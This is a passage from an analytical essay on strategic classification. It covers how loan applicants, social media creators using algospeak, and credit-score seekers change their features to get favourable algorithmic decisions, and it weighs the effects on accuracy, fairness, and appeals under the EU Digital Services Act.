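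The GitHub example also shows how acceptance-focused advice can stop working when many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that some tools automatically generate commits every day. If many applicants use them, commits stop indicating skill, and a retrained model may ignore them. Applicants who followed the advice then face rejection again. The paper proves that advice stays valid after retraining if a person's action gives no information about their true label beyond what their new features already provide. Changing effects of the label, such as commits, can break this condition, so the paper recommends changing only its causes.

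Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's responses are weak enough. In their experiments on credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to game the rule.

### A qualified person has nothing to improve

Improvement-focused advice suits an unqualified applicant, but it can be a poor deal for someone the classifier has wrongly rejected. Suppose 100 applicants have the same thin credit file and 40 of them would repay. The method can't tell which 40, so it treats each applicant as having a 40 percent chance of being qualified already. Now consider an action that leaves qualified people qualified and turns a share $s$ of the unqualified into qualified people. To be 95 percent confident of a good outcome, the lender needs

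$$0.4 + 0.6s \ge 0.95,$$

so $s$ must be at least 0.92. It therefore has to recommend something demanding enough to turn around 92 percent of the people who would have defaulted. The 40 who would have repaid anyway must do it too, although it does nothing for their true label.

If opening a credit card would be enough to get one of the 40 accepted, that is a much better option for her. She has a good defence for doing it, because she has nothing to improve, and a lender that promised to accept her would be promising to classify her correctly. But the lender can't make that promise only to qualified applicants. If it knew who they were, it could accept them without giving any advice. If it advises all 100 applicants to open a card, it ends up with 60 bad loans, so her defence doesn't justify making that advice the lender's policy.

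König and colleagues say gaming isn't necessarily bad, since it may be justified when a classifier performs a morally questionable task. They also accept that improvement-focused advice is not enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. If a visitor is refused entry to an event because a model relies on a spurious link between Covid risk and country of origin, they suggest showing the visitor that a different country would have lowered the predicted risk. The visitor can't act on this information to get in, but it is good evidence for a complaint.

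The applicant may know things about her job and her habits that the lender doesn't. She may also be wrong about herself, since plenty of people who default presumably expected to repay. The lender could estimate what share of the people it normally rejects are qualified by lending to a random sample of them, but this wouldn't identify which of the rest are qualified. Often, whether an applicant will repay isn't settled when the lender decides, because it depends on whether she keeps her job. It then makes more sense to ask what share of the people who change their features will turn out to be qualified.

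### The effect on accuracy

Suppose 100 rejected people manipulate their features and the lender accepts them all. If 60 are qualified, 60 false negatives vanish and 40 false positives appear, so the lender makes 20 fewer errors. If only 40 are qualified, it makes 20 more. When a share $q$ of the people who move are qualified, the number of errors changes by

$$(1 - q) - q = 1 - 2q$$

per person. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove this in general: when true labels don't change, error falls only if more than half of the people who move are qualified.

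However, institutions rarely care equally about both kinds of error. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) gives the firm a gain $u_+$ for every qualified person it accepts and a loss $u_-$ for every unqualified one. Manipulation then raises the firm's utility when the person is qualified and lowers it when they aren't, so the firm gains overall only if $q\,u_+ > (1-q)\,u_-$.

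This is why the cautious lender described earlier, with its threshold at 90 percent, rejects people with an 80 percent chance of repaying. Suppose it earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses nine on each default. If 100 of these people manipulate their way in, the lender's decisions become more accurate, with 60 fewer errors. But it loses 100 units overall, because it earns 80 on the loans that are repaid and loses 180 on the 20 that default.

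Suppose a lender's rule accepts anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified, and is as accurate as its features allow. Among rejected applicants with the same features, fewer than half are qualified. If the decision to manipulate depends only on a person's original features, fewer than half of those who manipulate their way to acceptance will be qualified, so manipulation must increase the number of errors. It still helps qualified people who were wrongly rejected. If 100 people with a 40 percent chance of being qualified all change their features and get loans, 40 of them should have been approved all along, but the lender also makes 60 bad loans.

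More surprisingly, Fokkema and colleagues find that error rises under such a rule even if people really improve. They call people "defiant" if their chance of being qualified stays the same, and "compliant" if it rises to match their new features. (They avoid the word "gaming" because people may follow an institution's advice in good faith.) Since people move only as far as the boundary, compliant people end up with a 50 percent chance of being qualified, where the classifier is least certain. For 100 people who each start with a 10 percent chance, the expected numbers are as follows.

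| Situation | People accepted | People who are qualified | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All move, defiant | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| All move, compliant | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The last row suggests that it is too simple to call recourse harmful whenever it increases error, as Fokkema and colleagues do. Errors rise from 10 to 50 even though 40 more people are qualified. If a good loan earns as much as a bad one loses, the lender breaks even on the 100 loans, just as it did when it refused everyone. The 50 people who now default may well be worse off, as Fokkema and colleagues stress, but 50 others get loans they repay.

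In their experiments, error rose from 11 to 30 percent in the compliant case on simulated data with two overlapping groups. With US census data on income and a standard method for generating advice, the error of five neural networks rose from 16 percent to between 27 and 38 percent. A separate model had to estimate how these people's true labels would have changed, since nobody could observe this. With the same advice method, however, the error of one model based on decision trees fell from 15 to 5 percent. Error also fell when the classifier was poor to begin with. On simulated data in the shape of two nested rings, the error of a model that could only separate the groups with a straight line fell from 52 to 36 percent.

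An institution that expects people to move can also adjust its rule in advance. The lender with a threshold of 60, whose applicants will move up to 25 points, can raise the threshold to 85, so that the people who reach it are those who started at 60 or above. Many of them must now raise their scores to be accepted, when they would have qualified under the old threshold without moving. If applicants are defiant, Fokkema and colleagues show that error is the same as if nobody could move. If they are compliant, they become better risks by moving, and error can fall.

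Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form isn't reliable enough for wide adoption. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which institutions and users adapt to each other over time. Some institutions in the model advise rejected users on what to change and also try to detect cheating. Most simulations end with users improving instead of faking. When almost no institutions do both, unqualified users go back to faking, which is easier. Detecting cheating may account for much of the benefit, so the result doesn't show that advice alone would work.

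### When most of the people who move are qualified

Manipulation can make even a carefully built rule more accurate if the people who manipulate their features are more often qualified than those features suggest. This can happen when the rule underrates their group. In the earlier example, the college admits everyone with an SAT score of at least 1150, but the right cut-off for disadvantaged applicants was 1100, so most of those who score between 1100 and 1150 are qualified. Keswani and Celis note that applicants can take admissions tests several times and submit only their best score, which takes time and money. If 100 of these disadvantaged applicants reach 1150 by retaking the test, and 60 of them are qualified, the college makes 20 fewer errors. But the right cut-off for advantaged applicants was 1200, so most of those just below 1150 are unqualified. If 100 of them also reach 1150 by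 retaking the test, and 40 are qualified, that adds 20 errors and cancels the gain.

Changing features can also correct errors when the change is easier for qualified people to make. This is the idea behind the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, from the 1970s. In Spence's job market, employers can use education to identify productive people even if it makes no one more productive, provided that productive people find it easier to get.

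Suppose a lender accepts applicants with credit scores of at least 60, and acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant. Raising the score by one point costs qualified applicants 0.04 and unqualified ones 0.08. An applicant who starts at 45 needs 15 more points, which cost 0.6 if she is qualified and 1.2 if she isn't, so only qualified applicants raise their scores. If 40 out of 100 applicants at 45 are qualified, this corrects 40 wrongful rejections and causes no wrongful acceptances. Fokkema and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a person's decision to change their score depends only on their features.

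How often manipulation is easier for people who deserve a favorable decision is an empirical question. Paying off a card every month is probably easier for someone who reliably pays bills, so that record can be a good signal. But an abuser can respell a word as easily as an activist can. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that manipulation is equally hard for qualified and unqualified people, as when students use generative AI for basic homework, which works equally well whether or not they know the material. Even so, they find that a firm that anticipates manipulation sets a higher threshold, and then faces more manipulation by qualified people and less by unqualified ones, because people just below a strict threshold are more likely to be qualified than people just below a lenient one.

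People may change their features because they want the decision to be correct. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, argue that "not all strategic behavior is gaming". Someone who uses a recommendation system, for example, gains nothing from fooling it into suggesting things they won't like. Levanon and Rosenfeld say incentives are aligned when some classifier makes no more errors on the changed features than the best classifier makes on the original ones.

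In one version of Levanon and Rosenfeld's model, each user has a rough idea of their own true label and changes their features to get the matching prediction. The user's self-knowledge and the system's data on past users can then correct each other. Levanon and Rosenfeld also simulated users of a shopping site, based on 290 people's real ratings of coats. The users adjusted their profiles so that the system's predictions would fit coats they had already tried. Their incentives were aligned with the system's once they had tried four coats. With 24, a training method designed for such users improved accuracy by up to 6.4 percent over the standard method.

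Lending is different because applicants who will default usually want the loan too. Only qualified applicants want a decision that is also the correct one. If the others knew they were likely to default and expected to suffer badly for it, they might prefer not to borrow, which would bring their interests closer to the lender's.

### Paying for someone else's mistake

A wrongly rejected borrower who moves from 50 to 60 at a cost of 0.4 is better off by 0.6 than if she had given up. But the lender's mistake still leaves her worse off by 0.4 than a correct decision would have. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise a version of this objection themselves, worrying that a focus on recourse distracts from the causes of insecurity and puts another burden on people who may have the least time, money and energy to deal with it.

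They reply that societies can reduce insecurity and improve recourse at the same time. They also point out that wealthy and powerful people already have most of the recourse that exists. Someone with money can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled, for example. Helping other people reverse decisions would give them an advantage that some already have.

This is a good reason to help people change their features, but it doesn't excuse a lender that knows its scores underrate people with thin files and leaves them to raise their scores on their own. A lender may also not notice the problem. Once the borrower has reached 60 and repaid her loan, the lender's records will contain a correct decision about someone who scored 60, but nothing to indicate that it was wrong to reject her at 50.

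Advice can also do harm. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only way to qualify is risky surgery. Recommending the surgery suggests that anyone who declines it has only themselves to blame. They propose a limit on how burdensome a recommended change can be. Above that limit, the institution would still tell people about the option but warn that it is probably too onerous. If many people reached the limit, that would be a sign the system itself needs reform.

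### Lying to get the right decision

Suppose the borrower overstates her income instead of opening a card, gets the loan and repays it in full. Judged by the true label, this is a correction, and the lender has made money. But she has lied about something the lender had good reason to ask about. She deserved a correct decision, but that doesn't mean she was entitled to lie to get it. She also couldn't be certain she would repay, and an applicant who goes on to default could have told the same lie with the same confidence.

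Venkatasubramanian and Alfano partially defend such changes, depending on the feature. A feature is relevant in a descriptive sense if changing it would change the decision, and in a normative sense if it *ought to* make a difference. They describe a Black job-seeker who changes their name so that employers will take their CV seriously, and a woman who removes signs of her gender from an academic application. Name and gender affect the decision but shouldn't, so the employer loses no information it had a right to use. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think such manipulation may be justified all things considered, though they accept that people will disagree about which features are relevant.

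That defence doesn't apply to income, which ought to matter to a lender. The number of credit cards an applicant holds is a harder case, because the lender cares about it only as a proxy for something it can't observe. An applicant who really opens another card isn't lying, since the record the lender reads is true.

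## Content moderation: rewording acceptable posts that a filter suppresses

When an activist rewords a post to get it past a filter, any change that helps can also damage her message, because the words the filter uses as features are the same words she wanted people to read. A loan applicant who opens a credit card to get approved doesn't have this problem, since she still receives the loan she asked for.

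### From the first version to the second

When the activist publishes her post about racism, the platform's software passes the text to a classifier, which scores it in several categories, such as hate speech or threats. A high score counts against the post. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how websites use commercial classifiers of this kind. The website sets its own thresholds, and it can delete a post that crosses one, hold it, put it behind an age barrier, or leave it up but stop recommending it. Some websites send borderline cases to a human moderator, but Social Media Today reports that in the second half of 2025 TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content in the EU without human review.

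It is harder to check whether a post breaks the platform's rules (its true label) than whether a borrower repays, because someone has to read the post and judge, and two careful readers may disagree. The rules are also mostly the platform's own. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their terms and conditions, rather than to remove content reported as illegal.

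| Step | Features | True label | Cost to the author | Benefit to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter scores the post | Original words, images and sound | Acceptable | Writing the post | Full reach, if the filter accepts it |
| The platform hides the post | Same | Same | Lost readers, sometimes lost income | None |
| The author looks for the cause | Same | Same | Time | A better guess at what to change |
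| The author posts a new version | Changed | Same | Editing time, a less clear message | Reach, if the filter accepts it |

The activist will usually notice if the platform deletes her post, but if it only stops recommending the post, she may see nothing except a low view count, which a dull post would get too. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict content. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes a public database of these statements, launched in September 2023. A platform's number of statements has little to do with the size of its audience. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) counts 184 million for Facebook and 53 million for Instagram, although by its figures Instagram has slightly more monthly users.

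When a platform doesn't clearly explain why a video was removed or got few views, users have to guess. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that users often treat the filter that removes videos and the system that recommends them as one thing, "the algorithm". That makes it harder to choose a remedy, because changing a word won't help a video that viewers skipped.

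Many creators reword their posts by trial and error. In the summer of 2022, 19 TikTok creators from the US, Britain and Canada described in interviews how they dealt with moderation. One said that TikTok had suppressed a video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times and let it reach the main feed on the eleventh attempt, after the creator had changed many of the words. In the utility model described earlier, the effort of every attempt is subtracted from the benefit of the one that succeeds.

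### Whose acceptable posts get caught

For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American social media users whether a site had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender participants, 46 percent reported losing content, compared with 26 percent of cisgender participants. So did 34 percent of conservatives and 25 percent of moderates. The only significant difference between Black and white participants was in lost accounts, which 16 percent of Black participants and 10 percent of white participants reported.

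These rates don't measure how many of the removals were mistakes. Haimson and colleagues analysed what 207 conservative, transgender and Black users said about the posts and accounts they had lost, and compared the descriptions with the sites' rules. Of the 66 transgender participants, 14 had lost posts as "adult" content that seemed to follow the rules. One said a site had flagged videos of their cats as sexual. Of the 100 Black participants, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice. Conservatives had more often lost posts that the rules did forbid, containing hate speech, pornography or false claims about Covid. In the terms used here, many of the conservatives' removals were correct rejections, while many of the transgender and Black participants' removals were false negatives.

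The researchers never saw the posts and relied on descriptions from the people who wrote them. The researchers also disclose that they are all politically liberal, which could have affected how they judged borderline cases.

Some of the bias may come from how people write as well as what they write about. Hartmann and colleagues summarise earlier research by Maarten Sap and colleagues, who found that surface markers of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than markers of English more typical of white writers. To get past a filter with this bias, a Black author might have to change dialect, which is a much larger change than replacing a single word.

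Haimson and colleagues also cite a press report about internal Facebook research from 2019. The researchers found that under a system proposed for Instagram, Black users were 50 percent more likely than white users to have their accounts automatically disabled. According to the report, managers stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial classifiers between March and August 2024, with more than five million queries. They used four collections of text that people had already labelled as hateful or not. The table gives the results for two of these collections.

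| Classifier | Long comments: acceptable ones flagged | Long comments: hateful ones missed | Short posts: acceptable ones flagged | Short posts: hateful ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

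All five classifiers did badly on acceptable short posts, perhaps because short posts give little context. They often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate, and they flagged too many acceptable posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, including posts that argued against hate speech. In one test, Google's classifier flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones. The classifiers also missed a lot of hateful text that contained no slurs.

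Half of the texts in these tests were hateful. On a real platform the proportion is presumably far lower, so a classifier with the same error rates would be wrong about a larger share of the posts it flags. If 20 of every 1,000 posts were hateful, a classifier with Perspective's error rates on long comments would catch 16 of them and also flag about 32 of the 980 acceptable posts. Two-thirds of the posts it flagged would then be acceptable.

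The companies may have improved their classifiers since 2024, and a platform can set a different threshold or add human review. But more recent decisions by large platforms still contain many errors. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when the centre read 77 posts that platforms had removed as hate speech and found that 35 of them broke no rule. It also read more than 1,400 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and concluded that 70 percent should have been removed. People had chosen to dispute all of these decisions, so the error rates don't apply to moderation in general. The report breaks the rates down by policy, so they don't show whether errors still affect Black or transgender users more than others.

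### Algospeak

Users who expect a filter to misclassify their posts often write in what they call algospeak. They respell a word, replace it with another word or an emoji, or move it from the caption into an image. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) gives the example of "seggs" for "sex" on TikTok, and looks at how users combine media as well as how they alter words.

The 19 creators interviewed in 2022 mostly used algospeak for subjects that TikTok's rules allowed, such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life and mental health. They complained mainly that the filter ignored context. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video for harassment because the word "harassment" appeared in it. When the creator partly disguised the word, the video stayed up. Disguising the word removed the feature that had caused the error without changing the video's true label.

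The interviewers recruited only people who had used algospeak, and 16 of the 19 were white, so the interviews can't show how common the practice is or who depends on it most. In the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), the linguist Kendra Calhoun says that TikTok users of all backgrounds censor their own language, but that those most afraid of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) points out that TikTok's fund for creators was open only to people with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views, so a creator whose videos TikTok suppressed could lose payments as well as viewers.

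Each change takes little time, but creators have to keep making changes. Some interviewed creators altered the same word in the caption, the hashtags and the on-screen text because they didn't know which the filter checked. Others whispered words or replaced them with gestures.

Algospeak also makes posts harder to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, found in tests on language models that heavier alteration made a message harder to detect and to interpret. They didn't test human readers, but the same trade-off seems likely, especially for people outside the author's community, such as the journalists for whom *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* was written. Someone who searches for the ordinary word may never find the post, so a video meant to explain contraception to strangers may not reach them.

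These changes can harm readers with disabilities more than other readers. Screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, may not be able to read words inside an image unless the author adds a description. Deaf viewers depend on captions, and one of the interviewed sex educators routinely altered words in the closed captions. The author decides whether the change is worthwhile, and the usual utility model omits its effect on these readers.

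The creators all said they had fewer problems when they used algospeak, and one put its success rate at 90 percent. But they couldn't know what would have happened to the same posts without it. Another creator talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others felt they had to disguise the subject. If that creator was right, the others were putting effort into changes they didn't need, like the applicants who overestimate a hidden threshold.

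Habit and imitation may account for some algospeak. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined the captions of more than 200,000 film-recap videos from 96 Chinese YouTube channels, most also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Videos with embedded advertisements had fewer alterations overall but more on a few topics that carried explicit warnings, possibly because creators take more care over which changes are necessary when a sponsor is paying. Zhao concludes that algospeak evades moderation as creators perceive it, but also reinforces restrictive norms. When enough people disguise a word, newcomers learn that they shouldn't use it.

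### Abusers can change words too

The activist's new spelling would work just as well for someone attacking the people she is defending. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in the text of at least 11 percent of the potentially harmful videos of teenagers it collected from the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. The search covered only known terms, so it would have missed new ones. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right content on TikTok, predicts that better detection will push hateful users towards subtler forms of expression, including their choice of sound.

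Platforms therefore have a good reason to train their filters to recognise the substitutes. Suppose a filter hides 100 posts because of one word, and 70 of them are acceptable. All 100 authors switch to the same substitute and get through, so the errors fall from 70 acceptable posts hidden to 30 abusive posts shown. Users then report the 30 abusive posts, and the platform retrains its filter to catch the substitute. If the filter still ignores context, it hides all 100 posts again. The 70 authors whose posts are acceptable have spent effort on a change that no longer works and must think of another. If the substitute is an ordinary word, the filter may also catch people who use it in its ordinary sense.

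Twelve of the 19 interviewed creators said they had seen TikTok learn substitutes in this way. A sex educator said the filter seemed to link "seggs" to sex after repeated use. That link was correct, but the filter still couldn't distinguish a lesson about sex from pornography, which was the original problem.

The innocent authors may also find it harder to keep up. Members of a close-knit group can agree on a new code and still understand each other, but a health educator who wants to reach the general public can't change vocabulary every few months without losing viewers. It is unclear how often this happens, because a substitute that works well is also hard for researchers to find.

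### Appealing in the EU

An appeal leaves the post as it is and asks someone to correct the decision. Under the DSA, the statement of reasons must tell the user how to contest the decision. The user can first complain to the platform for free. A user who loses, or who doesn't want to rely on the platform, can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, which is usually also free. Its decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith. Users can also go to court. These rights cover users in the EU, so an activist in the US depends on whatever appeal process the platform chooses to offer.

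The European Commission says that users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the law took effect, and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles very large platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. Where platforms disclosed outcomes, they decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1 percent of them. That total includes online shops, some of which reversed more than 90 percent. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent, YouTube 9.6 percent and Snapchat 11.8 percent.

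A high reversal rate could mean that a platform makes many mistakes, that it reviews complaints generously, or that only people with strong cases complain. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) warns against using the EU-wide totals to check any individual platform.

A moderation system with a high accuracy rate can still make millions of wrongful decisions. TikTok told regulators that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions proved correct. In the same six months it removed about 112 million items, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If 2.4 percent of the automated removals were wrong, that is about 2.5 million mistakes. TikTok also decided 15.4 million complaints and reversed its original decision in 46.2 percent of them, or about 7.1 million cases. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because people can complain about suspended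 accounts, reduced visibility and rejected reports as well as removals.

Very few people go further than an internal complaint. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The dispute bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of the cases they decided. Many of these rulings are not evidence of error, because a body may rule for the user by default when the platform doesn't send the disputed post. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 7,000 of its roughly 10,200 decisions this way. It ruled against platforms in 88 percent of all its decisions, but in 52 percent of the nearly 600 cases about removed posts where it could read the post.

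The 52 percent is the more useful figure for an author whose post has disappeared, though winning doesn't always restore the post. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. Complainants there ultimately got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases against TikTok, 53 percent against LinkedIn and less than 7 percent against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

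Appealing also takes time. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a case, with individual cases ranging from two weeks to three months. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that had been blurred to comply with the rules. The centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

Internal complaints also have problems. *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the Commission's preliminary view that Meta's appeal process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. Complaining too often can also be risky. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, over 90 percent of them on YouTube.

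### Choosing between rewording and appeal

Suppose that having the original post visible straight away is worth 1 to its author. If she rewords it, she has a chance $p_r$ of acceptance and keeps a share $k$ of that value, because the new version is less clear or harder to find. If she appeals, she has a chance $p_a$ of winning, and a share $d$ of the value remains when the decision arrives. With costs $c_r$ and $c_a$ for rewording and appealing, she does better to reword when

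$$p_r k - c_r > p_a d - c_a,$$

provided that the left side is above zero. If neither side is, she should give up.

An activist posts an announcement for a march tomorrow. An appeal that takes a week is worthless to her, since $d$ is zero. Suppose rewording has an 80 percent chance of success and preserves 90 percent of the post's value, and the effort reduces her utility by 0.1. The expected utility of rewording is then 0.62, so she rewords the post.

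A sex educator with a video that will be useful for years might choose differently. If people find the video by searching for the word she would have to disguise, rewording might preserve only 40 percent of its value, which lowers the expected utility to 0.22. Suppose an internal appeal reduces her utility by 0.05 and the video retains 90 percent of its value when the appeal ends. If her chance of winning is TikTok's reversal rate of 46.2 percent, appealing has an expected utility of about 0.37, and she should appeal. At YouTube's rate of 9.6 percent, the expected utility is only 0.04, and she should reword. Her actual chances depend on her case and may be better than average if her post clearly follows the rules.

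She can often post a reworded version now and also appeal to get the original restored. Appealing is especially useful if the platform has put a strike on her account, since posting a new version doesn't remove the strike. In one case from Romania, Appeals Centre Europe found that a TikTok post was not hateful and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike, which TikTok did.

Someone whose account is suspended has no post to reword, so an appeal is often the only realistic option apart from starting a new account with no followers. Outside review also works worst for suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms sent it the relevant content in fewer than 150. Most of the other users could expect only a default ruling in their favour, which the platform didn't have to follow.

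Hidden posts have been harder to appeal than deleted ones, partly because the author may not know that the post was hidden. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about posts with reduced visibility only in March 2026. Until then, an author who suspected that a platform was hiding her post could complain to the platform or try another dispute body, but rewording the post was probably quicker than finding out whether it was hidden.

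An appeal can help other people too. If the activist wins, the platform has an example of an acceptable post that its filter rejected, and can use it to adjust a threshold or retrain the filter. If she rewords the post instead, the platform has no sign that the first decision was wrong. She spends the time and effort to appeal, while other authors get much of the benefit of a corrected filter, so people who consider only their own posts will appeal less often than would be best for everyone.

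## Credit scoring: raising a score without becoming a safer borrower

A credit score predicts whether someone will fall behind on their debts, based on how they have borrowed and repaid so far. In the US, credit files don't include income or savings, and they often leave out rent. Borrowers can therefore raise their scores considerably without any change in their finances.

### What a credit score reads

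The companies that sell credit scores keep their formulas secret, but *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes an imitation that US Federal Reserve staff built from about 300,000 credit files. Each file lists a person's loans and credit cards, debts sent to collectors, public records such as bankruptcies, and inquiries from lenders. TransUnion condensed each file into 312 features, such as the age of the oldest account and the number of serious late payments, and the Federal Reserve's procedure kept the ones that predicted best. The resulting score ranks people from 0 to 100, so a quarter of people score 25 or less.

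The true label in this model is "bad" for anyone who falls at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 months, and "good" for people who keep up their payments. This label doesn't measure whether someone can repay a particular loan. A well-paid surgeon who forgets about a store card for three months is labeled "bad" despite having the money, and people can get a "good" label by borrowing from relatives to stay current on every account. Lenders usually ask about income separately, but a low score can be enough for a refusal.

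The file also depends on lenders' past decisions. Blattner and Nelson point out that people who can't get credit now will have less of a credit record later, so a gap in access to credit can perpetuate itself, which they call "credit score hysteresis". A qualified person with a thin file therefore has a good reason to look for a way to raise her score now, since waiting won't add to her file.

### Two ways to use $1,200

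Most credit scores depend partly on utilisation, the share of a credit card's limit that the holder currently owes. Utilisation explains the result in Keswani and Celis's example of the government cheque, mentioned earlier. Two people with equal incomes, debts and credit limits each receive $1,200. Suppose each already owes $2,500 on a card with a $5,000 limit. One puts the full $1,200 towards their card debt, and the other repays $600 and saves $600.

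| | Before the cheque | Repays $1,200 | Repays $600, saves $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | $2,500 | $1,300 | $1,900 |
| Savings | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| Savings minus debt | −$2,500 | −$1,300 | −$1,300 |
| Savings plus unused credit | $2,500 | $3,700 | $3,700 |
| Utilisation | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Both people are $1,200 better off than before, and both could get $3,700 in an emergency. But the first has lower utilisation and will get the higher score, because the credit file records the debt but not the savings. Keswani and Celis conclude that the two are arguably about equally likely to repay a new loan.

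That seems right on the day the cheque arrives, but the two people's finances differ afterwards. If the card charges 20 percent interest a year, the saver pays about $10 a month more than the other person. However, a card company can cut a customer's limit, perhaps just after the customer loses a job, and many landlords don't take cards. In either case, the saver would be the safer borrower.

People who put a windfall towards their debts may be in the habit of clearing them, while people who keep the cash may be expecting trouble, such as a cut in their working hours. If so, the difference in scores helps somewhat to predict risk, even though the payment itself hardly changed that risk. But the saver can lower their utilisation to 26 percent at any time by moving $600 from one account to the other. If many people do this because they have read about utilisation, it will predict risk less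 well.

### Paying early and opening new cards

Some people can lower their utilisation by repaying earlier, without repaying more. Card companies generally report a balance once a month, often the one on the monthly statement. Suppose someone charges $1,900 a month to a card with a $5,000 limit and always pays the whole bill when it arrives. She never pays interest, but her reported utilisation is 38 percent, the same as the saver's. If she pays $1,800 just before the statement date, it falls to 2 percent.

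Paying early costs her almost nothing, since she only needs to have the money a couple of weeks sooner. She borrows and repays as much as before, so her true label stays the same. But the early payment is a weak signal of safety, because it distinguishes her from someone who has no spare cash until payday. If the score uses only the latest balance, the benefit disappears as soon as she returns to her old routine, so paying early is mainly useful in the month before an application.

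If the saver opens a second card with a $2,000 limit and leaves it unused, their total limit rises to $7,000 and their utilisation falls from 38 to 27 percent. That is close to the utilisation of the person who repaid everything, even though the saver has repaid nothing. But the application adds an inquiry to their file and the new account lowers the average age of their accounts, both of which can reduce a score at first.

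The borrower with an almost empty file benefits from a card mainly because it creates a record, which takes months of payments to build. A fuller file also makes her score more accurate, but not necessarily higher, because the file will also show any payments she misses.

Whether a new card changes the true label depends on how she uses it. An unused card changes little. But the card lets her borrow another $2,000, and if she runs up a balance, she may become less able to repay the loan she opened the card to get.

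### Using someone else's history

A faster way to fill a thin file is to become an authorised user of another person's credit card. Authorised users can spend on the account but aren't liable for the debt. When the card company reports the account to the credit bureaus, the account's whole history goes into the authorised user's file, including the years before they joined. Someone who has never borrowed can get a long record of on-time payments in a few weeks.

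This was a side effect of a rule meant to help married women. In the 1970s, many of them couldn't get credit because the bureaus filed joint accounts under their husbands' names. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, therefore requires lenders to report accounts on which a spouse is an authorised user, and to consider those accounts when the spouse applies for credit. America's Credit Unions' *Authorized Users on Credit Cards and Credit Reporting* says that reporting other authorised users appears to be optional. But according to Avery and colleagues, lenders generally reported all authorised users without noting which were spouses, so scoring companies couldn't distinguish spouses from other users.

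Around 2007, companies began to sell this as a service called piggybacking. The customer pays a fee, the company finds a cardholder with a good record, and the cardholder adds the customer to their account in exchange for part of the fee. The customer never receives the card or its number, so they can't spend on it.

To estimate how much this could raise a score, Avery and colleagues added an imaginary card to each of the 232,467 files in their sample that had enough information to score. The card was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on the 100-point scale. People with no more than two accounts of their own gained much more, with their average rising from 44.6 to 64.0. Those whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points.

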